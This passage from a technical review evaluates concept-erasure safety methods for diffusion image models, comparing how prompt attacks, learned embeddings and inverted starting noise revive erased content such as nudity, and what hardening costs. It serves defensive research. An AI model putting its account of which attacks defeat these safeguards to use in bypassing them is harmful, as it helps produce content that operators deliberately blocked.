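Every picture starts from random noise, so a prompt can fail with one seed and succeed with the next. If a prompt produces the erased concept in 2% of pictures, a user who generates 35 of them has an even chance of at least one success. LoRAShield's attack test generated only one picture per prompt, so it gives an average over prompts but doesn't measure how much retrying the same prompt helps.

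People should also check a sample of the detector's decisions. NudeNet wrongly flagged many pictures from LoRAShield's edited LoRAs, and a detector that misses nudity would hide successful attacks.

Finally, the test needs enough prompts. Suppose an edited model blocks all of 150 independent prompts. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no success is $(1-p)^{150}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

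$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/150} \approx 0.02$$

If a model passes all $n$ test prompts, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about $3/n$. This is about 6% for 50 prompts and 2% for 150. Ruling out failure rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 prompts per object, but the results may not be independent because the prompts consist of five short templates, such as "A photo of" followed by the object's name, each run with 30 random seeds. If the seed made no difference, there would be only five independent results, and a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The actual upper limit lies somewhere between 2% and 45%, depending on how similar the pictures from each template are.

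### Broader, narrower and more detailed terms

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested reworded prompts on a much larger scale. Their benchmark covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each prompt names an object and can add a size, a colour and a material, as in "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or is left out, which gives 64 prompts (4 × 4 × 4) per object. With four pictures per prompt, the benchmark produces 20,224 pictures per model.

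The first of two erasure tests erased an object such as "car" and used the more detailed prompts for it. The second erased a whole category such as "vehicle" and used prompts for its members, such as "car" or "red car". The table shows how often CLIP, acting as the detector, still found the erased concept in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last column is the average over the 11 categories.

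| Method | Object erased, detailed prompts | Category erased, narrower prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 92.70% | 91.6% |
| UCE | 30.00% | 84.2% |
| RECE | 23.08% | 83.5% |
| MACE | 28.68% | 81.3% |
| SPM | 34.44% | 83.3% |
| ESD | 32.80% | 84.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.70% | 83.4% |

RECE and AdvUnlearn, which both use adversarial embeddings or prompts during the edit, had the two lowest rates on detailed prompts. This is some evidence that the adversarial search helps with readable prompts as well as gibberish. But even these two models drew the erased object about a quarter of the time. Saha and colleagues found that the rate rose as prompts moved further from the erased term, measured either by the number of changed attributes or by the similarity of CLIP embeddings. In one example, models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". This fits the calculation for closed-form edits,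 in which the correction to a prompt shrinks as its embedding overlaps less with the target's.

Erasing a category had very little effect on prompts for specific things within it. After the edit for "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 94.00% of cases with ESD and 93.20% with AdvUnlearn, compared with 95.65% for the unedited model. The largest reductions were for kitchen items and indoor objects, but the erased category still appeared in 57% to 66% of those pictures.

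Adversarial search made almost no difference in this second test. One likely reason is that AdvUnlearn's search keeps the original word in the prompt and adds a vector in front of it. The search can find many ways to make the model respond to "vehicle" again, but nothing directs it towards "car". Semantic augmentation adds related words such as "car", "bus" and "bicycle" to the list of blocked terms. The benchmark includes neither TRCE nor LoRAShield, so it does not measure how well such a list would work.

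Saha and colleagues came closest to testing a list when they erased 63 detailed variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and then used the prompt "a couch". When they erased all the variants in one edit, the models still generated couches. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. For teddy bears, erasing the variants one by one removed the object with all four methods shown.

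The result can depend on whether the items on a list are edited in series or jointly, as well as on which items are listed. This experiment is only a partial guide to synonyms because all 63 variants contain the same noun. A long series of edits may also change the model more than one joint edit does, which alone could explain part of the gain.

The choice of detector matters less here than in many other tests. Saha and colleagues also used three visual question-answering models to check for the erased objects. For ESD and the detailed prompts, the four detectors gave rates between 31.20% and 33.70%. The detectors could share the same mistakes, but the result cannot be due to a single odd detector.

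The values for ESD and AdvUnlearn deserve a little caution for another reason: both methods are based on fine-tuning, and according to the paper's limitations section, the study excludes such methods. The sample pictures also show only the other four methods. Perhaps the team added ESD and AdvUnlearn late and did not update the text.

### SafeRedir: ordinary, attacked and adaptive tests

SafeRedir, Liu and colleagues' own method, leaves the image model unchanged and runs alongside it. At each denoising step, a small network receives the prompt's embedding, the noisy latent and the step number, and estimates whether the picture is becoming unsafe. If so, the program shifts the vectors of the tokens responsible:

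$$\hat p = p + \alpha\,\lVert p\rVert\,\tilde\Delta$$

Here $p$ is a token's vector, $\tilde\Delta$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the vector moves by half its own length. The network learns the direction from matched pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, so training uses a form of semantic augmentation but no adversarial search.

The latent helps detection when a prompt's wording disguises a harmful request. On attack prompts from the MMA-Diffusion collection, a detector given only the text detected harm at 51.68% of denoising steps, compared with 74.72% for one given all three inputs. Detection at a single step is enough to trigger the shift, and the full detector flagged 99.60% of the prompts at one or more steps.

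Liu and colleagues compared SafeRedir with earlier methods on two fixed prompt collections, I2P and MMA-Diffusion, under the UnlearnDiffAtk attack, and under a version of that attack also meant to fool SafeRedir's detector. The table shows the ASR for nudity in the tests that include all the methods.

| Method | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ESD | 11.5% | 5.87% | 56.25% |
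| UCE | 8.92% | 38.67% | 82.81% |
| MACE | 3.99% | 2.40% | 62.50% |
| RECE | 6.81% | 28.97% | 39.06% |
| Receler | 6.81% | 27.57% | 46.88% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.88% | 1.03% | 4.69% |
| SafeRedir | 0.70% | 1.73% | 9.38% |

The ranking depends heavily on the test. MACE looks excellent on both fixed prompt collections but poor when the attack optimises prompts against it. ESD uses neither adversarial search nor semantic augmentation, yet it resists the MMA-Diffusion prompts far better than RECE and Receler, which both train against adversarial inputs. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, however, RECE and Receler are more resistant than ESD.

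AdvUnlearn does well in every column. A competing team produced these numbers, so they are better evidence than tests by AdvUnlearn's own developers. However, they don't separate the effect of AdvUnlearn's search from the effect of editing the text encoder.

Liu and colleagues use I2P and MMA-Diffusion as their "paraphrased" prompts, but neither collection isolates the effect of paraphrasing. People wrote the I2P prompts, some of which only hint at the harmful content, and an attack algorithm wrote the MMA-Diffusion prompts. A better test would reword one explicit request twenty ways and count how many versions still produce that content.

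For the adaptive attack, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adaptive}} = (1-\delta)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \delta\,L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first term rewards prompts that revive the concept, and the second rewards prompts that the detector classifies as safe. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values for $\delta$ and found an ASR between 1.56% and 7.81%, with the highest rate at $\delta = 0.8$.

They take this as a sign that SafeRedir withstands an attacker who knows about the detector. However, the ordinary attack had succeeded more often, in 9.38% of cases. Knowing about the defence should not make an attacker worse off, because setting $\delta$ to 0 reproduces the ordinary attack. The rates fit a test of 64 prompts, with six successes for the ordinary attack and five for the best adaptive one, so chance could easily explain the gap. Either way, the adaptive version seems to have added little, and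 a better-designed attack might do more.

Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only submit prompts to a hosted model, but someone who runs the image model themselves can leave SafeRedir out.

A hosted service could also use SafeRedir on top of an edited model. Adding it to existing edits lowered the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk by 44.47 percentage points on average. Most of that reduction must come from weakly protected models, since AdvUnlearn's ASR could fall by less than five points.

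### SAEParate: almost immune to one attack, open to another

In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026, a different group from the one behind RACE) give an example of how much the choice of attack can matter. Their method, SAEParate, adds a sparse autoencoder to one layer of the denoiser. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the layer's output as a long list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable in the picture.

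To block dogs, the program finds the features that respond to dogs more than to anything else and multiplies them by a negative number during generation. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, related concepts often share features, so suppressing dogs can also affect cats. SAEParate therefore adds a training loss that makes feature patterns more similar for pictures of the same concept and less similar for pictures of different concepts.

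The training text is fairly varied. Each object has 80 sentences, some of which replace the category's name with a narrower term, such as "goldfish" for "fishes" or "Gothic cathedral" for "architectures". The method does not search for adversarial prompts.

The main measure is unlearning accuracy, the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the target, so higher is better. The table shows how this accuracy changed under two attacks on object erasure. SAeUron is an earlier method that uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

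| Method | Before Ring-A-Bell | After | Before UnlearnDiffAtk | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron | 82.0% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 34.2% |
| SAEParate | 93.6% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 49.7% |

Ring-A-Bell hardly affects SAEParate, but UnlearnDiffAtk brings the erased object back in about half of the pictures. UnlearnDiffAtk, unlike Ring-A-Bell, adapts to the edited model, which probably explains much of the difference.

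Kim, Jung and colleagues describe SAEParate as robust to attacks that restore concepts and to variations in the prompt, but this overstates its robustness to UnlearnDiffAtk, under which it loses 45.2 percentage points. The comparison with SAeUron is fairer, and SAEParate does better both before and after each attack. Most of its advantage under UnlearnDiffAtk existed before the attack, however, since SAeUron loses 49.5 points.

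The usual test prompts for SAEParate also follow a fixed template, "An image of [object] in [style]". A high score on them shows that the method blocks the object's name in many styles, but gives little evidence that it blocks synonyms.

### M-ErasureBench: Receler's steady average

Weng and colleagues compared ESD, UCE and Receler on ten kinds of object, including airplanes, cats and trucks. They used text prompts, learned embeddings and specially chosen starting noise. They measured the "concept reproduction rate" (another name for the ASR) with the object detector GroundingDINO. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced the object in 96.14% of pictures when the prompt named it.

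| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt with the object's name | 26.47% | 18.47% | 15.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.72% | 36.93% | 14.79% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.20% | 35.67% | 12.40% |
| The same, with noise added to the reference picture | 74.00% | 54.20% | 15.07% |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.07% | 90.40% | 56.00% |
| Starting noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.33% | 95.20% | 79.00% |
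| Starting noise from the edited model, empty prompt | 92.87% | 94.93% | 94.40% |

Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, is the only method whose average does not rise under Ring-A-Bell. Weng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is effective against such attacks.

The results vary widely between objects around this average. Weng and colleagues report in their supplement that the attack raised the rate for automobiles from 50.67% to 78.89%, and for ships from 26.67% to 34.67%. For several other objects, the attack worked less well than simply typing the name. The rate fell to zero for cats, deer and horses, and from 25.33% to 11.33% for frogs.

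An attacker would use whichever prompt works better, so we take the higher of the two rates for each object. Receler then averages 19.0%, still far below ESD's 66.72%. However, UCE does slightly better than Receler on automobiles, with a rate of 72.67% under Ring-A-Bell.

Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are hard to erase because they look so different from one another. The detector could also contribute if it sometimes classifies a van or a truck as an automobile. The attack sets were apparently not all the same size, since 78.89% corresponds to 71 pictures out of 90 but to no whole number out of 150.

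It is also unclear how much of Receler's advantage comes from adversarial training, because Receler adds small erasing modules to the denoiser, whereas ESD changes existing weights and UCE solves for new ones directly. The right comparison would be with a version of Receler trained without the adversarial prompts.

Ring-A-Bell is again the only text attack in the benchmark, and it does not adapt to the edited model. Receler did much worse against UnlearnDiffAtk, which does adapt, with an ASR for nudity above 40% both in Liu and colleagues' tests and in those for SAGE. The steady 15% therefore shows that Receler resists ready-made attack prompts for most everyday objects, which is a narrower conclusion than Weng and colleagues draw.

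### Embeddings learned from a picture

The learned embeddings come from Textual Inversion, a technique for personalising image models. The user supplies a picture, and the program adjusts a new token's vector until the frozen model can predict the noise in noisy versions of that picture. Adding the token to a prompt then produces similar pictures. Weng and colleagues ran 1,500 optimisation steps for each reference picture.

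Learning the embedding on the edited model itself brought the object back in over 90% of pictures for ESD and UCE and in 56.00% for Receler. Receler's rate again varied widely between objects. For dogs, it rose from 2.00% when the prompt named the animal to 92.00% with a learned embedding, while for birds it rose only from 2.67% to 18.00%. AdvUnlearn had a similar weakness in its own tests, where the most successful attack learned a new token vector.

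Embeddings learned on the original model worked less well, probably because they often end up near the object's usual embedding, where the edit has its strongest effect. Adding slight random noise to the reference picture before learning the embedding made the attack much stronger against ESD and UCE. Weng and colleagues think the noise makes the embedding drift in meaning. If so, the embedding would act much like a synonym, which also refers to the object from a different place in the embedding space. Receler's average barely changed, perhaps because its training had covered more of that space.

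Weng and colleagues take these results to mean that current methods break the link between text and image without removing the concept. This is plausible, but the experiment lacks a control. Textual Inversion is designed to reproduce things a model has no word for, such as a particular toy or pet, so it might produce something like an airplane even in a model that had never seen one. Running the attack on a model trained without airplanes would show how much of its success depends on knowledge that survived the edit.

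### The choice of starting noise

A user can also choose the starting noise instead of leaving it to chance. The usual way is to take an existing picture and run the sampler backwards. DDIM, a common sampler, involves no randomness after the start, so each of its steps can be approximately reversed:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon$$

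Here $\epsilon$ is the denoiser's noise prediction, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the latent gets noisier. At each step, the program removes the predicted noise from the latent, then adds the same noise back in the larger amount that the next step requires. The final noisy latent is called the inverted latent, and the model can roughly rebuild the picture from it.

Weng and colleagues ran the inversion on each edited model, then generated pictures from the inverted latents with an empty prompt. All three models reproduced the object in more than 92% of pictures. The edits act mainly on the response to particular words, so an empty prompt largely avoids them. When the prompt named the object, the rate fell to 57.47% for ESD and 59.73% for Receler, but only to 91.20% for UCE.

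An attacker does not need the edited model for the inversion. Inverting with the original model gave rates of 57.33% to 95.20% for an empty prompt. Weng and colleagues also inverted pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used the resulting latents on edited versions of 1.4, which gave 89.93% for ESD, 78.07% for UCE and 90.47% for Receler. Compared with latents from the matching original model, the rates were higher for ESD and Receler but lower for UCE, which fell from 95.20%, although Weng and colleagues write that the rates are consistently higher.

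This attack is less alarming than its success rate might make it seem, because the attacker must already have a picture of an airplane and gets back a very similar one. The inverted latent holds much of the information in that picture, so the test partly measures how well the model copies its input. The attack is a serious problem for image-editing services that want to keep certain content out, but its success is weak evidence that the model can generate that content from text.

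Random noise also affects whether the object appears, and a user can exploit this without any skill by generating several pictures. When the prompt simply named the object, ESD still drew it in 26.47% of pictures. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, someone who generated five pictures would have a 79% chance of getting the object at least once.

Weng and colleagues propose a defence, IRECE. Partway through generation, it uses cross-attention to find the regions of the latent that correspond to the target concept, and replaces them with fresh noise. The edited model then regenerates those regions. With latents from the edited model and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate from 92.87% to 35.14% for ESD, from 94.40% to 42.20% for Receler and from 94.93% to 54.47% for UCE. IRECE uses neither adversarial search nor varied wordings. Like SafeRedir, it protects the model only while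 it is running, so a person with the model's files can remove it.

### Which tests cover the combination

None of these comparisons combines adversarial search and semantic augmentation in a single edit. For image models, the direct evidence on that combination is LoRAShield's small ablation, which used prompts containing the target word. MixAT tests the combination much better, but on language models.

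Saha and colleagues' benchmark and M-ErasureBench provide evidence mainly about adversarial search, which AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler use. The search seems to help with detailed wordings and attack prompts, but it does almost nothing when the edit names a category and the prompt names one of its members. This evidence is indirect because the methods also differ in other ways.

SafeRedir and SAEParate both learn from varied or paired text and do not search for attack prompts. TEA, which Farashah and colleagues introduced in August 2026, trains on pairs of explicit and harmless prompts, so it belongs with them under a broad definition of augmentation. TEA and SafeRedir both have low ASR on fixed attack prompts, which shows that a model can resist many attacks without training on any.

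A direct test for image models would compare four versions of one erasure method: plain, with the search, with a synonym list, and with both. All four would need the same number of training steps, so that extra training could not explain a difference. The test would include prompts with narrower terms, such as "car" for "vehicle", and an attack optimised against each version separately.

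## What hardening costs in benign output and computing time

The operator of an image service may want to block nudity but still produce Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* for an art student or an anatomical drawing for a nurse. These benign prompts resemble explicit ones, so their embeddings overlap. An edit to the model that covers more wordings of explicit prompts also changes more of this overlap.

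### How the block spreads to harmless prompts

In a made-up example with embeddings of length about 1, "nudity" is at (1, 0, 0), its synonym "bare body" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "a painting of Venus" is at (0.6, 0.5, 0.62). A closed-form edit trained only on "nudity" changes the matrix's response to the first direction, where the Venus prompt has a component of 0.6. An edit that also covers "bare body" changes the response to the second direction too, so the length of the affected part of the Venus prompt rises from 0.6 to √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78.

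An adversarial search that finds a harmful shift in the second direction has the same effect. A larger search radius strengthens this effect, because a longer shift changes the output more and the erasure loss pushes harder against it. Loose synonyms are risky for a similar reason. "Bare skin", for example, describes a dermatologist's photograph about as well as an explicit one.

S-GRACE normally searches for eight adversarial embeddings per round. When Yin and colleagues doubled this to 16, the ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 12.68% to 11.97%, or one fewer successful attack in 142 prompts, while FID on COCO captions worsened from 15.01 to 15.96. They explain that the extra embeddings cover more of the target concept but also distort more of the concepts around it. On these numbers, the drop in ASR is too small to justify the worse FID, although a difference of one prompt could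 easily be chance.

The usual ASR for nudity can improve when a model is damaged in this way. If NudeNet detects the exposed body in a painting of Venus, the picture counts as a successful attack, so a model that can no longer paint Venus gets a better score.

### AdvUnlearn: a list of retained prompts

The protective term in AdvUnlearn compares the edited and original models on prompts that should keep working:

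$$L = L_{\text{erase}}(\theta,\delta^*) + \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tilde c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\tilde c,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde c$ is a retained prompt, and $\rho$ is 0.3 for nudity and 0.5 for styles and objects. Zhang and colleagues built a list of 243 prompts by putting "a photo of" before object names from the ImageNet and COCO image collections. Each update uses five of these prompts, chosen at random, and needs a noise prediction from both models for each.

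The unedited model had an FID of 16.70, and plain ESD raised it to 18.18. Adding the search raised it to 26.48. The protective term then lowered it to 19.88 but increased the ASR. Editing the text encoder instead of the denoiser gave an FID of 19.34.

However, the list probably omits the harmless prompts closest to the target concept, because a language model first removes every prompt related to that concept. Keeping such prompts could undo the erasure. Zhang and colleagues say that the list is meant to preserve general output, not particular objects, and they show good pictures of objects missing from it, such as a toilet and a cassette player. Those objects are unrelated to nudity, so the pictures don't show whether harmless images close to it are preserved.

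### SAGE: many cheap comparisons, then a few costly ones

Predicting noise takes a lot of memory. According to Zhu and colleagues, a graphics card with 40 GB can handle at most five retained prompts at a time. SAGE therefore checks a larger batch with the text encoder alone and runs the denoiser only for the prompts that need it:

1. The original and edited encoders each summarise every retained prompt in the batch as one vector. Stack these vectors as the rows of two matrices, $F^*$ and $F$.
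2. The first protective loss compares all the pairwise similarities:

$$L_{\text{graph}} = \lVert F^*F^{*T} - FF^T\rVert^2$$

3. For each prompt, the program computes the cosine similarity between its original and edited vectors. It selects the $k$ prompts with the lowest similarity, which have drifted most.
4. For those $k$ prompts, it adds AdvUnlearn's noise-prediction loss, here called $L_{\text{image}}$.

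The full loss is $L_{\text{erase}} + \rho_1 L_{\text{graph}} + \rho_2 L_{\text{image}}$.

The similarities in the second step are not enough by themselves. Suppose the original encoder puts "cat" at (1, 0) and "tree" at (0, 1), and the edited one puts "cat" at (0, 1) and "tree" at (−1, 0). All the dot products are the same, so $L_{\text{graph}}$ is zero, even though "cat" now has the old vector for "tree". The third step detects this change because each prompt's similarity to its own old vector has dropped to zero.

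SAGE can still protect only what is on its list. It makes a longer list affordable, but someone has to put Venus on it.

### S-GRACE: anchors from the target's surroundings

S-GRACE holds a set of anchor prompts $a_1, \dots, a_Q$ in place with

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{\beta}{Q}\sum_{j=1}^{Q}\lVert f_{\theta^*}(a_j) - f_\theta(a_j)\rVert^2$$

where $f_{\theta^*}$ and $f_\theta$ are the original and edited text encoders, $Q$ is 16 and $\beta$ is 1.2. This needs no denoiser at all. It compares each anchor with its own original vector, so it would also catch the swapped cat and tree.

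The anchors are words that GPT-4 lists as associated with the target, which for nudity might be "beach" or "bath". They should lie closer to the target than AdvUnlearn's general objects do, and an edit is likely to damage concepts near the target.

Without the anchors, the ASR fell to zero, but FID rose to 87.27 and the CLIP score fell from 29.44 to 16.70, so the model was useless. The choice of anchors affects these scores much less. When Llama 3 supplied the list instead of GPT-4, FID was 15.26 and the CLIP score was 29.37, although the ASR nearly doubled. Both lists may protect ordinary pictures equally well, or COCO captions may contain too few of the target's neighbours to show a difference.

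### AEGIS: no retained prompts

AEGIS protects the weights instead of any particular output. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss, and let $g_r = \theta - \theta^*$ be the distance and direction the weights have moved so far. ($g_r$ is also the gradient of the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$.) The program replaces $g_e$ with

$$\hat g = \begin{cases} g_e & \text{if } \langle g_e, g_r\rangle \ge 0 \\[4pt] g_e - \omega\,\dfrac{\langle g_e, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

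and then updates the weights by subtracting a small multiple of $\hat g$. The angle brackets denote the dot product, and $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the weights have moved by (1, 0) and the erasure gradient is (−2, 1). An ordinary update would go in the direction (2, −1), taking the first weight further from its original value. The dot product is −2, so the two gradients conflict. With $\omega = 0.5$ the corrected gradient is (−1, 1), and with $\omega = 1$ it is (0, 1), which leaves the first weight where it is.

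The rule only weakens the part of an update that would move the weights further in the direction they have already moved. It never moves them back. Li and colleagues describe the rule as removing a harmful component from the retention update, but the formula removes a component from the erasure gradient.

The value of $\omega$ starts at 0 and changes by 0.1 after each conflicting update:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - 0.1\,\text{sign}(s), \qquad s = \frac{\langle g_e', g_r'\rangle}{\lVert g_r'\rVert^2}\,\langle g_e, g_r'\rangle$$

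The primes mark values from the previous update, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1. The printed formula does not quite match Li and colleagues' statement that $\omega$ gradually increases as conflicts appear. The weights barely change in one update, so two conflicts in a row make both dot products negative and $s$ positive, which lowers $\omega$. It rises mainly when a conflict follows an update without one. Either the description or the formula may contain a mistake.

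The method needs only a copy of the original weights, which ESD keeps anyway. Li and colleagues compared several versions for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again under UnlearnDiffAtk:

| Version of AEGIS | ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method | 8.45% | 17.43 | 0.305 |
| $\omega$ fixed at 1 | 14.08% | 17.31 | 0.308 |
| Plain penalty on distance, without the conflict rule | 26.24% | 19.84 | 0.284 |
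| Retained COCO prompts in place of the distance penalty | 9.93% | 18.15 | 0.295 |

Using retained prompts works almost as well as the data-free version, whose main advantage is therefore convenience. The conflict rule matters more than whether prompts are retained. Oddly, the plain penalty also produces worse ordinary images, even though it is meant to keep the weights near their original values.

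Li and colleagues also list AdvUnlearn with an ASR of 64.79% and an FID of 19.34. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, these figures belong to two different models. The edited denoiser had an ASR of 64.79% and an FID of 19.88, and the edited text encoder had an ASR of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34. AEGIS has a lower ASR and a better FID than either model.

Even a small change in the weights can noticeably alter some pictures. A few weights may matter a great deal for generating skin but very little for anything in COCO, and AEGIS treats them like all the others.

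### One test, nine models

FID values from different papers are hard to compare because the score depends on the number and choice of captions. After AdvUnlearn's edit for nudity, the model has an FID of 19.34 on Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 captions and 15.04 on the 30,000 that Yin and colleagues used. The unedited model has FIDs of 16.70 and 14.05 on the same two sets.

Yin and colleagues compare eight methods under matching settings. The table covers nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ASR is the attack success rate under UnlearnDiffAtk, and the other two scores come from COCO. The last column gives the time for a complete edit.

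| Method | ASR | FID | CLIP score | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 14.05 | 31.34 | – |
| ESD | 80.00% | 14.36 | 30.12 | 40 |
| RECE | 65.49% | 14.45 | 30.95 | under 1 |
| RACE | 47.00% | 16.05 | 29.42 | 72 |
| Receler | 42.25% | 14.10 | 31.02 | 90 |
| STEREO | 30.99% | 15.70 | 30.23 | 40 |
| CPE | 30.28% | 13.89 | 31.19 | 54 |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 15.04 | 29.30 | 1,170 |
| S-GRACE | 12.68% | 15.01 | 29.44 | 4 |

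The two methods with the lowest ASR both lower the CLIP score. But the trade-off varies between methods, since CPE beats RACE on every measure here. For nudity, ESD, RECE, Receler and CPE all have better FID and CLIP scores than S-GRACE, which contradicts Yin and colleagues' claim that S-GRACE has superior image quality. The claim holds up better for Van Gogh's style, where S-GRACE has better scores than the other two methods that reach an ASR of zero.

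CPE's FID is slightly better than the unedited model's. One version of S-GRACE, with a stronger pull towards the target concept during the search, even reached 11.98. FID compares generated pictures with real photographs, not with the model's earlier output, so a model can change considerably while its FID improves.

### What a good average hides

Suppose 50 of 10,000 test captions describe classical nudes. If an edit ruins those images, lowering their average CLIP score from 31 to 15, but doesn't change the rest, the overall average falls by only 0.08 points. That drop is easy to miss when methods differ by a point or more.

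Something similar seems to have happened when Yin and colleagues erased the scene of Mickey Mouse in front of Cinderella's castle. The model should still be able to draw the closely related subjects of Mickey Mouse alone and the castle alone. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.43 to 31.32. But Yin and colleagues then changed the instruction for choosing anchors to ask the language model for phrases that are sensitive during erasure, and they report that this preserved Mickey Mouse and the castle better. The first version had presumably damaged both somewhat, with little effect on the average score. They show the improvement only in sample pictures, so the size of the damage is unknown.

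Results from tests on specific objects can also differ from FID results. Yin and colleagues measured almost the same FID for RACE after erasing churches (19.03) as after erasing parachutes (19.93). But in RACE's original tests, recognition of other objects was 4 percentage points lower than with ESD after erasing churches, and 16 points lower after erasing parachutes. The two papers trained their models separately, so this comparison is only suggestive.

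A proper neighbour test for nudity would involve generating statues, anatomical drawings, medical photographs and swimwear before and after the edit, and having people judge whether the pictures were still usable. SAGE does the equivalent for styles by checking other artists' styles after erasing one artist.

### Counting the denoiser's runs

Most of the computing time goes into running the denoiser. To train on a partly denoised latent, the program first has to make one. If it stops at a random point in a 50-step run, it completes 25 steps on average, and guidance requires two passes through the denoiser per step, for an average of 50 passes.

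A plain ESD update then needs two more passes through the original model and one through the edited model, for a total of 53. An inner search adds to this. In Yin and colleagues' description of AdvUnlearn, every search step makes a new latent, so it takes 50 passes plus one for each model, or 52. For $V$ variants of the target, $K$ search steps per variant and $R$ retained prompts, one update takes

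$$V\,(52K + 53) + 52R$$

passes, if each retained prompt also needs its own latent. This gives:

| One update | Passes |
|---|---:|
| No search | 53 |
| 30 search steps | 1,613 |
| 30 search steps and 5 retained prompts | 1,873 |
| The same, with a separate search around each of 5 variants | 8,325 |

The count leaves out the extra work of computing gradients, but it roughly fits the measured times. By this count, with five retained prompts, 30 search steps should take 5.1 times as long as one. Zhang and colleagues measured 78.57 seconds per update with 30 steps and 12.13 with one, a factor of 6.5. Over 1,000 updates, that is about 21.8 hours compared with 3.4. The one-step version had a slightly worse FID (19.92 instead of 19.34) and a higher ASR.

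Several techniques reduce the number of passes. RACE makes one latent and reuses it for all ten search steps, so a search takes 60 passes instead of 520. SAGE's search runs only the text encoders. For semantic augmentation, the program can draw one variant at random for each update, so a longer list adds no computation per update, although covering the whole list may take more updates. In a closed-form edit such as TRCE's, an extra variant needs only a pass through the text encoder.

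### Where S-GRACE saves its time

S-GRACE takes four minutes, 90% less than the 40 minutes Yin and colleagues list for ESD and STEREO, and 99.7% less than AdvUnlearn takes. RECE is faster, taking about three seconds.

Searching takes less time in S-GRACE than in RACE because S-GRACE runs far fewer searches. It runs 32 in 1.2 minutes, or about 2.3 seconds each, while RACE runs 1,000 in 30 minutes, or 1.8 seconds each. AdvUnlearn runs 800 searches at about 71 seconds each, which accounts for 950 of its 1,170 minutes.

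The edit itself is also faster, taking 2.8 minutes with S-GRACE and 42 with RACE. S-GRACE's erasure and anchor losses compare only the text encoder's outputs, so the 200 weight updates don't run the denoiser. By the same count as before, the whole edit takes about 32 × 60 = 1,920 denoiser passes, compared with 53,000 for 1,000 updates of plain ESD. Skipping the denoiser in these updates also saves memory, although the search still has to compute gradients through it.

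Hardening with fewer and shorter searches leaves models vulnerable to some attacks. CCE, the attack that learns a new token vector from pictures, succeeded in 59.86% of cases against S-GRACE but only 5.63% against STEREO, which uses CCE as its search. Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to the much larger number of samples that CCE uses. More computing time alone does not ensure protection, since CCE also succeeded in 57.75% of cases against AdvUnlearn.
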